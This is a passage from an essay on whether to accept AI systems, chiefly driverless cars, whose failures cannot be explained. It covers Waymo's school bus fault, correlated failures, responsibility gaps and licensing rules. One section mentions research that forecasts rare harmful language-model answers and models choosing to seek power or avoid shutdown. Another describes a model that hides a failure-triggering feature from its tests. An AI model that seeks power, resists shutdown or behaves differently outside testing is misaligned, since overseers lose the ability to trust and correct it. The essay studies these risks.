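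Explanations have also misled doctors. In the 1980s, many gave heart attack patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats are a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in a randomised trial, patients on two of the drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give a more general defence. They argue that a doctor can be justified in believing an algorithm's result if a reliable process produced it, even if she can't follow the process. Evidence of reliability comes from testing the software, checking that its results hold up under small changes, drawing on expert knowledge, and looking at its past successes and failures. Transparency tends to move the problem elsewhere, because someone who uses a second program to explain the algorithm then has to trust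 that program. Durán and Jongsma think the doctor still has to work out what is best for the patient, even when the result is reliable.

Peters defends scientists' use of opaque AI, but he objected when a critic took him to mean that a reliable model was enough. He also wants developers to monitor and constrain the model, and to offer explanations that match what the model did closely enough for the purpose.

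### How far the comparison goes

A driving system's software may have changed since last month, whereas aspirin is the same molecule it was in 1950. A drug company that changed its product that often would have to keep running new trials.

A record can also mislead when people start to act on it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes several models that researchers trained to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model learned that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the hospital data, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have taken away the care that was keeping those patients alive. The researchers caught the error because this model consisted of readable rules. They decided against using a more accurate neural network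 because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see.

As London could reply, a trial in which the model actually made the decisions would have exposed the problem, but some patients might have died in it, while reading the rule harmed no one.

Doctors had used aspirin for about eighty years before researchers linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from viral infections. The researchers found the link by comparing sick children with healthy ones, without knowing the mechanism, and cases fell steeply once parents heard the warnings. So people can use the record alone to find a danger and remove it. But somebody had to think of looking at feverish children separately, and the overall record of a very safe drug gave them little reason to.

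The comparison with medicines therefore supports relying on the record of one version of a system, for the same task and in similar conditions, as long as someone keeps counting the harm. The record becomes weaker evidence when the version or the conditions change, and knowing the causes of past failures helps people judge how much weaker.

### Whether the record carries over

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove that test results can't always settle this. They construct two models. One is reliable and gives each case x a score s(x), on which its decision depends. The other gives the score:

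s′(x) = s(x) + W × v(x)

Here v is some feature of the case and W is the weight that the second model gives it. The feature is zero in every test case, so the two models give identical answers and score the same on accuracy, confidence and every other measure based on those answers. After deployment, cases turn up in which v is 1, and if W is large enough, the second model gets them wrong. Someone with only the test results could have done no better than guess which model was which. For a driverless car, v might be 1 when the car meets a type of temporary traffic light that none of the test cities used.

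Shakhovska and colleagues say this case is constructed and don't claim that ordinary models usually contain such a feature. They also show that the problem shrinks only gradually if the feature is very rare in testing instead of absent. They propose examining how sensitive a model is to each feature, which would reveal the large W. This works in the proof because the reliable model is available for comparison, but a regulator has no such model and would have to decide which of a system's many sensitivities look suspicious.

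Knowing why a system fails makes it easier to predict how it will do somewhere new. If engineers know only that a fleet has had one unexplained crash in 50 million miles, they have to assume that a new city will be like the old ones. If they know that low sun on wet road markings confused the cameras, they can find out how often those conditions occur in the new city, and they may expect problems in Seattle that they never had in Phoenix.

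### School buses in Austin

Waymo found a cause when its cars began driving past stopped school buses, and described it in the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had long had features to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The new software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo put the release on most of its cars in mid-September, and the first known case came on 22 September.

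Waymo's fleet had passed 100 million miles in July, according to *NHTSA to investigate Waymo after an AV hit a child* (Wessling, 2026). Those miles could not have revealed the fault that later made its cars pass school buses more often, because the fault did not exist yet. Waymo's engineers noticed the change in October and traced the problem. Between 5 and 17 November they updated all 3,067 cars to prioritize staying stopped for a school bus.

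Much of the evidence comes from Austin, Texas, where the school district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The district documented 19 incidents in the 2025 school year, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). It asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused, saying it believed its fixes were sufficient.

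Waymo also defended itself with its overall record. A spokesperson said in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than human drivers. That may well be true, but the district was asking about one fault, illegally passing school buses, and an average over every kind of street doesn't measure that.

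The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident on 12 January 2026, after the update. Just before 8 a.m., an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children on East Oltorf Street. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it during that stop, and nobody was hurt.

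In a list of incidents, this one looks just like those of the previous autumn, but this time the car stopped and waited, as the update intended, and then a remote worker gave it the wrong answer. The worker may have had a poor view, or perhaps the software should have recognised the signals without asking. The NTSB is still investigating. The November repair may have worked, and Waymo has a second problem that no change to the first piece of software would solve. Someone who had only the count of incidents would conclude that the repair had failed.

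### Whether a repair worked

If a failure is common, the record alone can show fairly quickly whether a repair has helped. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the fault between 25 September and 14 November, or about 1.7 a week. Two school weeks without a citation would have been good evidence of an improvement, because the chance of that happening if nothing had changed was e^(−3.4), or about 3%.

Repairs for rare failures take much longer to confirm. Suppose the operator in the invented city tries a repair for the five unexplained deaths a year. As with the fleet that has not killed anyone, a clean record is good evidence of improvement only once the old rate would have produced about three deaths. At five a year, that takes about seven months, and the record would show only that the rate had fallen, not that it was zero. Engineers who know the cause can recreate the conditions in a simulator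 and run the repaired software through them thousands of times in a day. An explanation is therefore most useful for the rarest failures, but these also leave engineers the least evidence for finding one.

Even when failures are frequent, a count of them can be hard to interpret. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents came after the repair. The repair could still have reduced the rate, because the fault had been widespread for only about nine weeks before it. For example, 27 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 over the next 30 weeks of school would be a drop from three a week to one.

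Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. If the incidents stopped then too, the later ones happened in roughly 13 weeks of school, compared with about 9 weeks for the earlier ones. For the later incidents to outnumber the earlier ones, the weekly rate must have fallen by less than a third (9/13 is 69%). The November repair would then have left most of the problem in place, even though the incidents stopped in March. NHTSA has kept the totals confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether this is what happened.

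### One flaw in every copy

All 3,067 cars had the school bus fault. When many copies of a system make the same error at once because they share a flaw, it is called a correlated failure. An average does not show how likely such a failure is.

Take a million human drivers, each of whom has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a certain day, independently of the rest. Then take a million identical machines that either all work or all fail, with the same 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. With N = 1,000,000 and p = 0.0001:

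expected failures, drivers or machines = Np = 100

standard deviation, drivers = √(Np(1 − p)) ≈ 10

standard deviation, machines = N × √(p(1 − p)) ≈ 10,000

The standard deviation measures how far the number of failures typically strays from its average. The drivers have between 70 and 130 failures on nearly every day. The machines have none on 9,999 days in 10,000 and a million on the remaining day. Expected harm is the same if each failure does the same harm, but each would probably do more when a million happen in one day, because a city's hospitals can treat 100 injured people in a day but not a million.

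The machines' record would also be misleading. After 1,000 days the drivers would have had about 100,000 failures, enough to estimate their failure rate very precisely. The machines would have a 90% chance of a perfect record (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905), which would look the same as the record of machines that never fail.

Real fleets lie somewhere between these extremes, but it takes little correlation to make a difference. If ρ is the correlation between any two copies' failures (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always fail together), the standard deviation is:

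√(Np(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ))

With ρ at only 0.0001, this comes to about 100, ten times the figure for independent drivers.

The danger of a shared flaw depends on what triggers it. Cars with the school bus fault failed only when they met a bus in a certain way, so the failures were spread over weeks and several cities. Failures like that add up with mileage much as human errors do, so a long record is a fair guide to them. The San Francisco power cut affected the whole local fleet in one evening. For that kind of failure, the number of large power cuts the fleet has been through matters far more than the number of miles. Even after ten power cuts without trouble, the chance of trouble in the next one could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

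Human drivers aren't entirely independent either, since ice or a public holiday can make thousands of them crash more often on the same day. Shared software also has a great advantage because engineers can repair every copy. Waymo updated its whole fleet in 12 days, but nobody can do the same for the other drivers who passed the bus on East Oltorf Street. Wessling reports that in an earlier case, Waymo recalled 1,212 robotaxis in May 2025 because they might hit chains and gates, a problem it had already dealt with in an update the previous November.

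Engineers need to know the cause of a failure to know which copies of a system to repair. Waymo could list the cars with the school bus fault because it had traced the fault to particular software releases. If a crash has no known cause, the cautious assumption is that every car running the same software could fail the same way. Cars from another company might share the flaw if both companies bought the faulty part from the same supplier.

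### Failures too rare for testing

Companies that make general-purpose language models have a similar problem on a larger scale. They may test a model on a few thousand prompts and then release it to people who send billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate how often failures too rare to turn up in the tests will happen. Most of the researchers work at the AI company Anthropic.

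A language model's answers vary, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on another try. For each test prompt, the researchers estimate the probability p of a particular harmful answer, by asking many times or by calculating it from the model's own probabilities for each word. They convert p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. For the riskiest prompts, statistical theory suggests that the share S of prompts with a score above ψ follows a straight line:

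ln S = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Among n prompts, about one should score above the level at which S = 1/n, so the forecast for the riskiest of n prompts is ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, where a is negative. In the following invented example, testers have measured the first two rows and forecast the others:

| Number of prompts | Chance that the riskiest prompt gets a harmful answer |
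|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

A tester who sent each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But a million prompts would probably include at least one that produces the harmful answer about once in 15 tries. Even if each of a million prompts had only a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, sending each one once would carry a 63% chance of at least one such answer.

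Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 test prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest of up to 90,000 prompts would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and this happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The method also did well at predicting when a model would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down, though only in multiple-choice questions.

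The researchers acknowledge the method's limits. Because it relies on ten scores, an unlucky choice of test prompts can make its forecasts inaccurate. They never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would take six. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, but real users find new uses for a model, and attackers change their prompts when the old ones stop working.

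A more basic limit for unexplained failures is that someone has to specify the harmful behaviour before the method can count it. The method can estimate how often a model will explain how to make chlorine gas, but only if a tester has thought to check for that. It is therefore a good tool for rare failures that people foresee, but no help with failures nobody has imagined. It also doesn't show why the riskiest prompts work.

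### Explanations, true and false

By 2026, researchers could often establish that a particular factor had contributed to an AI system's error. Peters lists several ways to do this. They can hide the part of an image that seems to have mattered and see whether the answer changes, or compare what different explanation methods pick out. In a language model, they can replace one internal feature with another, as in the experiment that changed a model's answer from Austin to Sacramento. All these methods require access to the system, and some require the model's internal numbers, which companies that sell closed models don't give their customers.

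Researchers could not fully explain why a large network made an error, or list everything else that would trigger the same error. Shakhovska and colleagues note that the faithfulness of common explanation methods is fragile, and that hardly anyone has established how well it holds up when conditions change. Waymo's account of the school bus fault identifies which part of the software changed and what the cars wrongly determined, but not why the new prediction method led a stopped car to determine that it was in the way. Waymo could fix that decision without knowing why. But the same predictions presumably feed into many other decisions, and the account gives little idea of where else they might go wrong.

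A false explanation can be worse than none. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) list seven ways in which explanations go wrong, with examples from credit scoring. An explanation may be unfaithful, citing an applicant's steady employment when the model never used it. It may be unstable, so that running the same explanation program twice on the same decision gives different lists of important factors. A company may also cherry-pick, telling a woman that she needed a higher income but not that the model would have accepted her if she were a man. Explanations can also be irrelevant, incoherent or unnecessary, or they can reveal private information. The researchers warn that a convincing explanation can lead a doctor to follow bad advice because it fits what she already believes.

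In the invented city, a false explanation could lead to more deaths. The engineers might blame the five deaths on low sun, adjust the cameras, and persuade the city to let the fleet do twice as much driving. If the sun had nothing to do with it, the same flaw would kill about ten people a year instead of five, and nobody would be looking for it. If the engineers had admitted that they didn't know the cause, the city would have had a reason to hold the fleet at its old size while they kept searching.

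Durán and Jongsma are right that an explanation needs evidence of its own, but engineers can often get that evidence by testing the explanation's predictions. If low sun caused the crashes, the old software should fail in simulated low sun and the repaired software should not. If the old software also misses pedestrians on overcast days, low sun was at most one of the causes.

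## Who answers for a failure nobody can explain

Engineers sometimes fail to find the cause of a fatal crash. The victim's family may then hear everyone involved deny doing anything wrong. If this happened more often with machines than with human drivers, families might have a complaint against the machines that they don't have against people. The last premise of the argument for acceptance, that unexplained failures give no one a stronger complaint, would then be false.

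### What a family can ask for

After a death, a family can ask what caused it, who is to blame, who will pay, and who will tell them what happened. Each question can have a different answer. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), imagine a scientist who stumbles because a fly gets in her eye. She breaks a tube of poison, and her colleagues die. She caused their deaths but isn't to blame. She would be to blame if she had dropped the tube on purpose, and she could be if her job included checking the tubes for cracks and she had skipped the check.

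Someone who is not to blame may still have to pay, as an insurer does. A blameless person may also owe an account of what happened. In Bernard Williams's example, a lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own. Most people would expect him to speak to the parents if they asked.

Everyone knows that the operator's cars were involved in the five unexplained deaths in the invented city, and the operator can pay the families without knowing what went wrong. It is much less clear who is to blame, or what the operator could tell the families.

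### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. Manufacturers normally answer for defects in their products, runs his argument as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises it, but they can't control or foresee everything that a learning machine will do. Society must either ban such machines or accept that sometimes no one is responsible. Robert Sparrow argued similarly about autonomous weapons in 2007. He considered the programmer, the commander and the machine itself, and concluded that it would be unfair to hold any of them responsible. In steps, the argument is:

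1. A person is morally responsible for a harm only if she had control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. AI systems cause some harms that no person could control or foresee.
3. The systems are not morally responsible either.
4. So no one is responsible for some of the harms that AI systems cause.
5. Someone ought to be responsible for harms of this kind.

Kiener (2024) points out in *AI and Responsibility* that no one is responsible for the movements of the planets, and nobody calls that a responsibility gap. So to reject autonomous weapons altogether, Sparrow also needed the claim that a war can be just only if someone bears responsibility for the deaths in it. Anyone who rejects driverless cars for the same reason needs a similar claim about deaths on the road.

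Someone may be to blame for an unexplained crash even if nobody can identify them, and in that case there is no responsibility gap. Lauwaert and Oimann give the example of stepping in chewing gum, where whoever dropped it is to blame but is long gone. When engineers can't find the cause of a crash, they may not know whether anyone is to blame. A practitioner quoted in *No One to Blame* (2026) says that in ordinary software one can trace a problem to line 300 of a particular file, but that AI is less straightforward because it is probabilistic. A careless mistake in training the system might therefore leave no trace. The family could reasonably suspect such a mistake, and the operator could not prove them wrong.

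There may also be too many people at fault to sort out who is responsible, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Nearly 200 people died when the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Belgium in 1987. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the AI responsibility gap comes down to either this problem or the question of whether a group can be responsible as a group. That argument fits a robotaxi fleet quite well, because one company usually builds the software, runs the cars and decides where they go.

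### Knowing that something could go wrong

Lauwaert and Oimann reject the first step of the argument, at least where it requires control at the moment of the harm. Suppose a man who knows he has epilepsy decides to drive, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. He had no control over the car when it hit her, but he is responsible because he knew the risk and took it. They think the same is true of a commander who uses an autonomous weapon or the occupant of a self-driving car, since both know what kinds of accident can happen even if they can't predict a particular one. They accept that there may still be a gap in responsibility if no one could have foreseen the kind of accident that happened.

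Their reply covers most unexplained crashes, since anyone who runs a fleet knows that cars hit people. But the example is persuasive largely because the man put the cyclist in more danger, whereas the operator in the invented city cut everyone's risk by four fifths. If knowing that accidents happen were enough to make someone blameworthy, Williams's lorry driver would be to blame, and so would every other careful driver who ever hit anyone. Lauwaert and Oimann show that someone can be responsible without control, but that person may still have done nothing wrong.

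Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, addresses this by asking two questions in turn. In one of her invented cases, robots help care home residents to stand. The developers worked with physical therapists to make the robots safe, and the robots adapt to each person. A resident, Tom, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. For no discernible reason, the combination makes the robot pull too hard and too fast, and it wrenches his shoulders and wrists.

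Porter attributes the harm to the people who delegated the task to the machine, both the manager who used it on the day and those who designed and approved it. She holds them responsible even though they had given up control and did not foresee the injury, so she too denies the first step. She considers blame separately, and thinks they are to blame if they were negligent, if they weighed only how likely and how severe the harm was and ignored other moral values, or if their purpose did not justify the risk.

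Porter's approach suits unexplained failures because much of it can be applied without knowing the cause. One can ask whether sparing staff heavy lifting was worth the risk to Tom without knowing what the lawnmower had to do with the failure. By the same test, the operator in the invented city is responsible for the five deaths, but saving 80 lives a year is a very good justification for the risk. Negligence is harder to rule out, because the cause the engineers failed to find may involve it. The operator could also be to blame for what it did after the first of these deaths, such as giving up the search for the cause too soon.

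### Whether anyone needs to be responsible

Others accept there are gaps but don't think they matter. Demirtas (2025), in *AI responsibility gap*, calls the gap "not new, inevitable, unproblematic", which amounts to denying the fifth step. Demirtas had earlier sided, in *Against resultant moral luck* (2022), with those who think results don't change how responsible a person is. If they are right, a careful driver who kills someone leaves the same gap as a machine does, so such gaps existed before AI.

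Peter Königs argues in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* that responsibility gaps are less worrying than they seem, but Marc Champagne questions whether one can consistently accept that they exist and deny that they are a problem. Whether these gaps are a problem depends on what holding people responsible is supposed to achieve.

One aim of holding someone responsible is to prevent the failure from happening again. Lauwaert and Oimann say that if an algorithm ignores all women's job applications, a programmer can repair it, and nobody has to be punished to prevent a repeat. They admit that a system may have so many layers that the programmer can't find the fault, which is the difficulty with an unexplained failure. Punishing a blameless programmer would not help find the fault, but a company that expected to pay for every unexplained death would have a reason to keep looking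 for it.

Another aim is to affirm that the victim mattered. Lauwaert and Oimann reply that a funeral does this too. It does, but the people who hold the funeral already know the victim mattered, so it is no substitute for some acknowledgement from whoever put the car on the road.

Many people also want wrongdoers to suffer. When a robot kills someone, they look for a person to punish, but there may be no one who deserves it. John Danaher called this problem a retribution gap in 2016. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, explains that Danaher is worried about trust in the law, because the public expects the law to manage the desire for retribution. Kraaijeveld replied that this desire rests on intuitions that don't justify it. Gogoshin rightly doubts that this meets Danaher's worry, since an unjustified desire can still damage trust in the courts. Königs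 answers the worry better by arguing that the law can impose penalties to prevent future harm, and that these may also satisfy the public. If they don't, there is a danger that the public will settle for punishing whoever was closest to the failure.

### Answering without being at fault

Kiener denies that anyone has to choose between a guilty person and nobody at all. He thinks many people are responsible when AI causes harm, in a sense he calls strict moral answerability. A person is answerable for a harm if she:

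- caused it or contributed to it, and
- had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

Everyone who drives has an obligation to try not to hit people, so a lorry driver who hits a child is answerable to the child's parents even if he was not careless. They can ask him to explain what happened from his side, say what care he took and acknowledge his part in it. Kiener thinks a short answer can be enough, such as that he did his best and could not have prevented it. The parents are entitled to hear this from him even if they already know it.

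Kiener builds on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a father had good reason to take his children to the beach but couldn't, he still has that reason afterwards, so he should take them the next day or at least apologise. The driver's reasons for avoiding the child likewise still apply after the accident, and answering to the parents is part of the next best thing he can do. If he shrugged and called it bad luck, he would hurt the parents again by showing that their child meant nothing to him.

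David Shoemaker and other philosophers hold that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the driver's judgement was fine. One could agree and still think the driver should speak to the parents, as a matter of decency instead of responsibility. For the argument about acceptance, that distinction matters less than whether the family gets an answer.

Kiener's AI cases involve Carol, who designs a car's software, and Dan, who owns the car. The software sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for clear weather and speeds up. Dan has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly on wet roads. The software's mistake and the tyres together cause a crash that neither would have caused alone. Kiener holds both Carol and Dan answerable for the whole crash, and he would add the testers, regulators and designers who contributed. No one becomes less answerable because more people contributed,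 although someone who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer.

Kiener's view is harder to apply to an unexplained failure than he suggests. He excuses people whose work played no part in the failure. If Carol's faulty backup system would have caused a crash, but Dan's settings caused it first, only Dan has to answer for it. When nobody knows what caused the crash, nobody can tell which of them has to answer. The company is easier to identify, because it put the car on the road and was obliged to keep it from hitting people, whichever part failed.

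The company's answer will also be worse than the lorry driver's. Kiener says answering does not require a detailed explanation, so a company can answer for a crash it does not understand. But the driver knows he was careful and can honestly say so, while a company whose engineers have found no cause can't say the crash was beyond its control. It can answer by saying what it knew when it deployed the car, what it has checked since, and what it still doesn't know, though the parents of a dead child may find that inadequate.

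### Regret and taking responsibility

Kiener argues that with so many people answerable, no family can question them all, and questioning only a few would be unfair to them. His solution is for someone to volunteer. In an earlier paper, *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, he had considered whether people could make themselves responsible for AI's harm just by saying so. Critics objected that a declaration can't create responsibility from nothing. On his newer view it doesn't have to, because the volunteer was already answerable and is only giving others permission to question her first.

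Kiener thinks Carol and Dan may fittingly feel agent-regret, as the lorry driver does. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze proposes that designers are morally entangled with what their systems do, though he sees why they might feel they have escaped responsibility, since they work in large teams, far from the harm. Moral entanglement seems right for an engineer who learns that software she worked on has killed someone. It would be worrying if she felt no more than someone reading about the death in a newspaper. But a fleet's engineers know there will be about 20 deaths a year, and it would be too much to ask them to feel each one as the lorry driver feels the death he caused.

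An engineer's private regret does little for the family unless she or the company acts on it. After the death in Dallas, Waymo said it was saddened. By Kiener's standard, Waymo also owed the man's family an account if they asked for one, even though the police said nobody was at fault. Waymo could have given a good one, because it knew when the car had detected him and why the car had slowed down.

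There is little direct evidence on whether taking responsibility without fault satisfies people who have lost someone. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites a study in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines, but expected developers to pay more. An apology with no payment would therefore probably disappoint many families. Some will want punishment, and no apology or payment will satisfy them. They would be just as dissatisfied if a blameless human driver had killed their relative, so their dissatisfaction alone doesn't strengthen their complaint against a machine.

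### From loans to crashes

People who want explanations from AI systems often have decisions about loans or parole in mind. Grant and colleagues describe duties of consideration, some concerning what the decision-maker knows and others how she acts on it. A parole board that follows an opaque risk score may not know whether the score reflects anything that should count against a particular prisoner. If it doesn't know, it has failed to consider him properly, even if the score is usually accurate.

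Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) starts from the interests of the person affected by a decision. People spend much of their lives subject to institutions they can't easily leave, such as courts and employers. To protect their interests there, they need to understand the rules well enough to plan around them, and the reasons for a decision against them well enough to challenge it. An applicant who learns that the bank misread her income can correct the mistake and apply again.

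These arguments don't fully apply to accidents. When a car fails to detect a pedestrian, nobody is considering her case, so it can't be considered badly, and she can't appeal. But people made decisions that affected her when they chose where the cars would drive and how they would behave near pedestrians. The duties Grant and colleagues describe could plausibly apply to those decisions. If the company never asked how well its cars detect wheelchairs, it failed to consider wheelchair users, whether or not its cars have hit any of them.

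Vredenburgh's argument can be extended in a similar way to pedestrians, who can't opt out of a fleet on public streets. They have an interest in knowing how the cars behave around them, and after a crash the survivors have an interest in knowing enough to hold the company to account. These interests can entitle them to a serious investigation and a truthful report of its results, including an admission that it failed, but not to an explanation that nobody has.

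### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel. The next day, the local police chief suggested that the crash would have been hard to avoid whoever was driving, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows.

The National Transportation Safety Board's final report in 2019 gave a very different account. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. Its software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, switching several times. With each switch it discarded its record of her movements, so it never determined that she was crossing the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. When the software finally recognised the danger,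 it waited a second before reacting, a delay Uber had added to prevent braking for false alarms, and by then it was too late to stop.

Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, and a few months earlier it had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. They gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber's safety culture and supervision of operators, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did.

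Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The Tempe crash looked unavoidable on the first day, and it took an outside investigation to establish that several people were at fault, so there was no responsibility gap. The investigators could criticise Uber without knowing why its software took a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. Any engineer could foresee that the software would sometimes misclassify someone, and Uber had removed much of what might have saved her when it did, so in Porter's terms the high-level principals had a great deal to answer for.

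Only Vasquez, the person in the car, faced criminal charges. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls the nearest human operator a "moral crumple zone" when that person absorbs more responsibility than is fair. The description fits Vasquez only partly, since the investigators thought she was at fault. But it seems unfair that the people who had put her alone in the car, with a dull task and no working backup, faced no charges. Driverless taxis have no one in that seat, so a prosecutor seeking charges after one crashes would have to start with the company or its remote staff.

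### Refusing a system because of a gap

Even if nobody is to blame for some deaths, that is a weak reason to refuse a system that saves lives. Suppose that human drivers cause 100 deaths in the invented city each year, and that a driver is to blame for 85 of them and nobody for the other 15. At worst, nobody is to blame for any of the fleet's 20. Accepting the fleet then means five more deaths with no one to blame and 85 fewer with someone to blame. To refuse the fleet because no one is to blame, the city would have to prefer 85 deaths that are someone's fault to five more that are no one's.

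Sparrow's reason for refusing autonomous weapons does not support refusing driverless taxis, because a city that licenses taxis does not intend anyone to die. An army that uses a weapon does intend to kill, and it is plausibly wrong to do that without being ready to take responsibility for the deaths.

A better reason for refusal is that nobody can oversee the system. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour and might send an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. Its user can't check every message, but she can set rules beforehand, inspect what the system has done and revise the rules. She is answerable for its mistakes because she had the chance to take these precautions. Baum and colleagues conclude that people should wait to deploy a high-risk system that allows no such oversight.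 Waiting is sensible for a secretary, where the only harm is inconvenience, but it is harder to accept where people die in the meantime. Baum and colleagues don't say how many deaths would be too many to justify waiting.

The premise that unexplained failures give no one a stronger complaint is therefore true only if someone answers for them. The families of the five can insist that the operator keep its logs, search properly for the cause, and tell them what it has and hasn't found. If it refuses, they have a complaint however many lives the fleet saves, because the fleet could have saved the same lives with an honest operator. If it does all this and still finds nothing, they are left without an explanation, but so are many families of people killed in crashes with human drivers, because some drivers flee, die in the crash or can't remember it.

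## Rules for deciding which systems may be used

A regulator must decide whether to license a fleet of self-driving vehicles before anyone knows whom it will kill or whether engineers will be able to explain the deaths. Some rules for this decision compare the total harm a system causes with the total harm people cause. Others compare the system's behavior with a good driver's. Liability rules determine who pays after a licensed system hurts someone.

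### Germany's balance of risks

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving to write rules for automated driving. A former constitutional judge chaired it, and its members included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Its *Report* (2017) contains twenty rules. Under the second, licensing a system is justified only if the system is expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which the commission calls "a positive balance of risks". Under the third, if the balance is positive, risks that technology can't avoid are no reason to keep the system off the road. Under the sixth, introducing safer systems may be a duty, though the commission has doubts about forcing people to use them.

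These rules are close to the argument for acceptance. They rely on the premise that the system causes less harm than people and on the prediction that it will continue to. The word "unavoidable" is hard to apply to an unexplained failure, because engineers who can't find the cause of a crash can't say whether better technology would have prevented it. A regulator could reasonably treat such a failure as unavoidable for now, but only if the engineers had searched properly for the cause.

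The commission's ninth rule forbids offsetting victims against one another but allows programming that reduces the number of injuries in general. The commission compares such programming to compulsory vaccination. If the programming lowers every road user's risk equally, it was in the interest even of those who later die. Frick defends the second vaccine with nearly the same reasoning. Neither argument justifies a fleet that saves many passengers but endangers wheelchair users, even though such a fleet would reduce harm overall. The commission also holds that a death caused by an automated car remains a wrong, even if the car's maker did everything reasonable and so owes no compensation.

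### A careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for the roads to be safer than they would be without these vehicles. The second aim resembles the German rule. The first uses a standard by which, according to *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, the law already judges human drivers.

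The Act leaves the details to a statement of safety principles. The Department for Transport published a draft in *Automated vehicles* (2026) in June and consulted on it until 9 September. BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association, reports that the final statement is due to go before Parliament in 2027. Ministers have therefore not yet had to apply the principles to a real vehicle.

Choosing the standard took years. The government's legal advisers, the Law Commissions, offered three options in their review: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who is never at fault in an accident, or safer than the average driver. Respondents agreed only that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general. In a later consultation, 56% supported the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a higher standard and others because they doubted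 the cars could meet this one.

The draft defines careful and competent driving by behaviour. Its ten principles include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, behaving predictably and responding safely to emergency services. Some people had asked for a numerical target instead, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department declined because British fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results for some time, police data are unreliable in some areas, and the results would arrive only after ministers had decided whether to authorise a vehicle. These are good reasons, given how many miles vehicles must drive before their death rate can be compared with that of human drivers.

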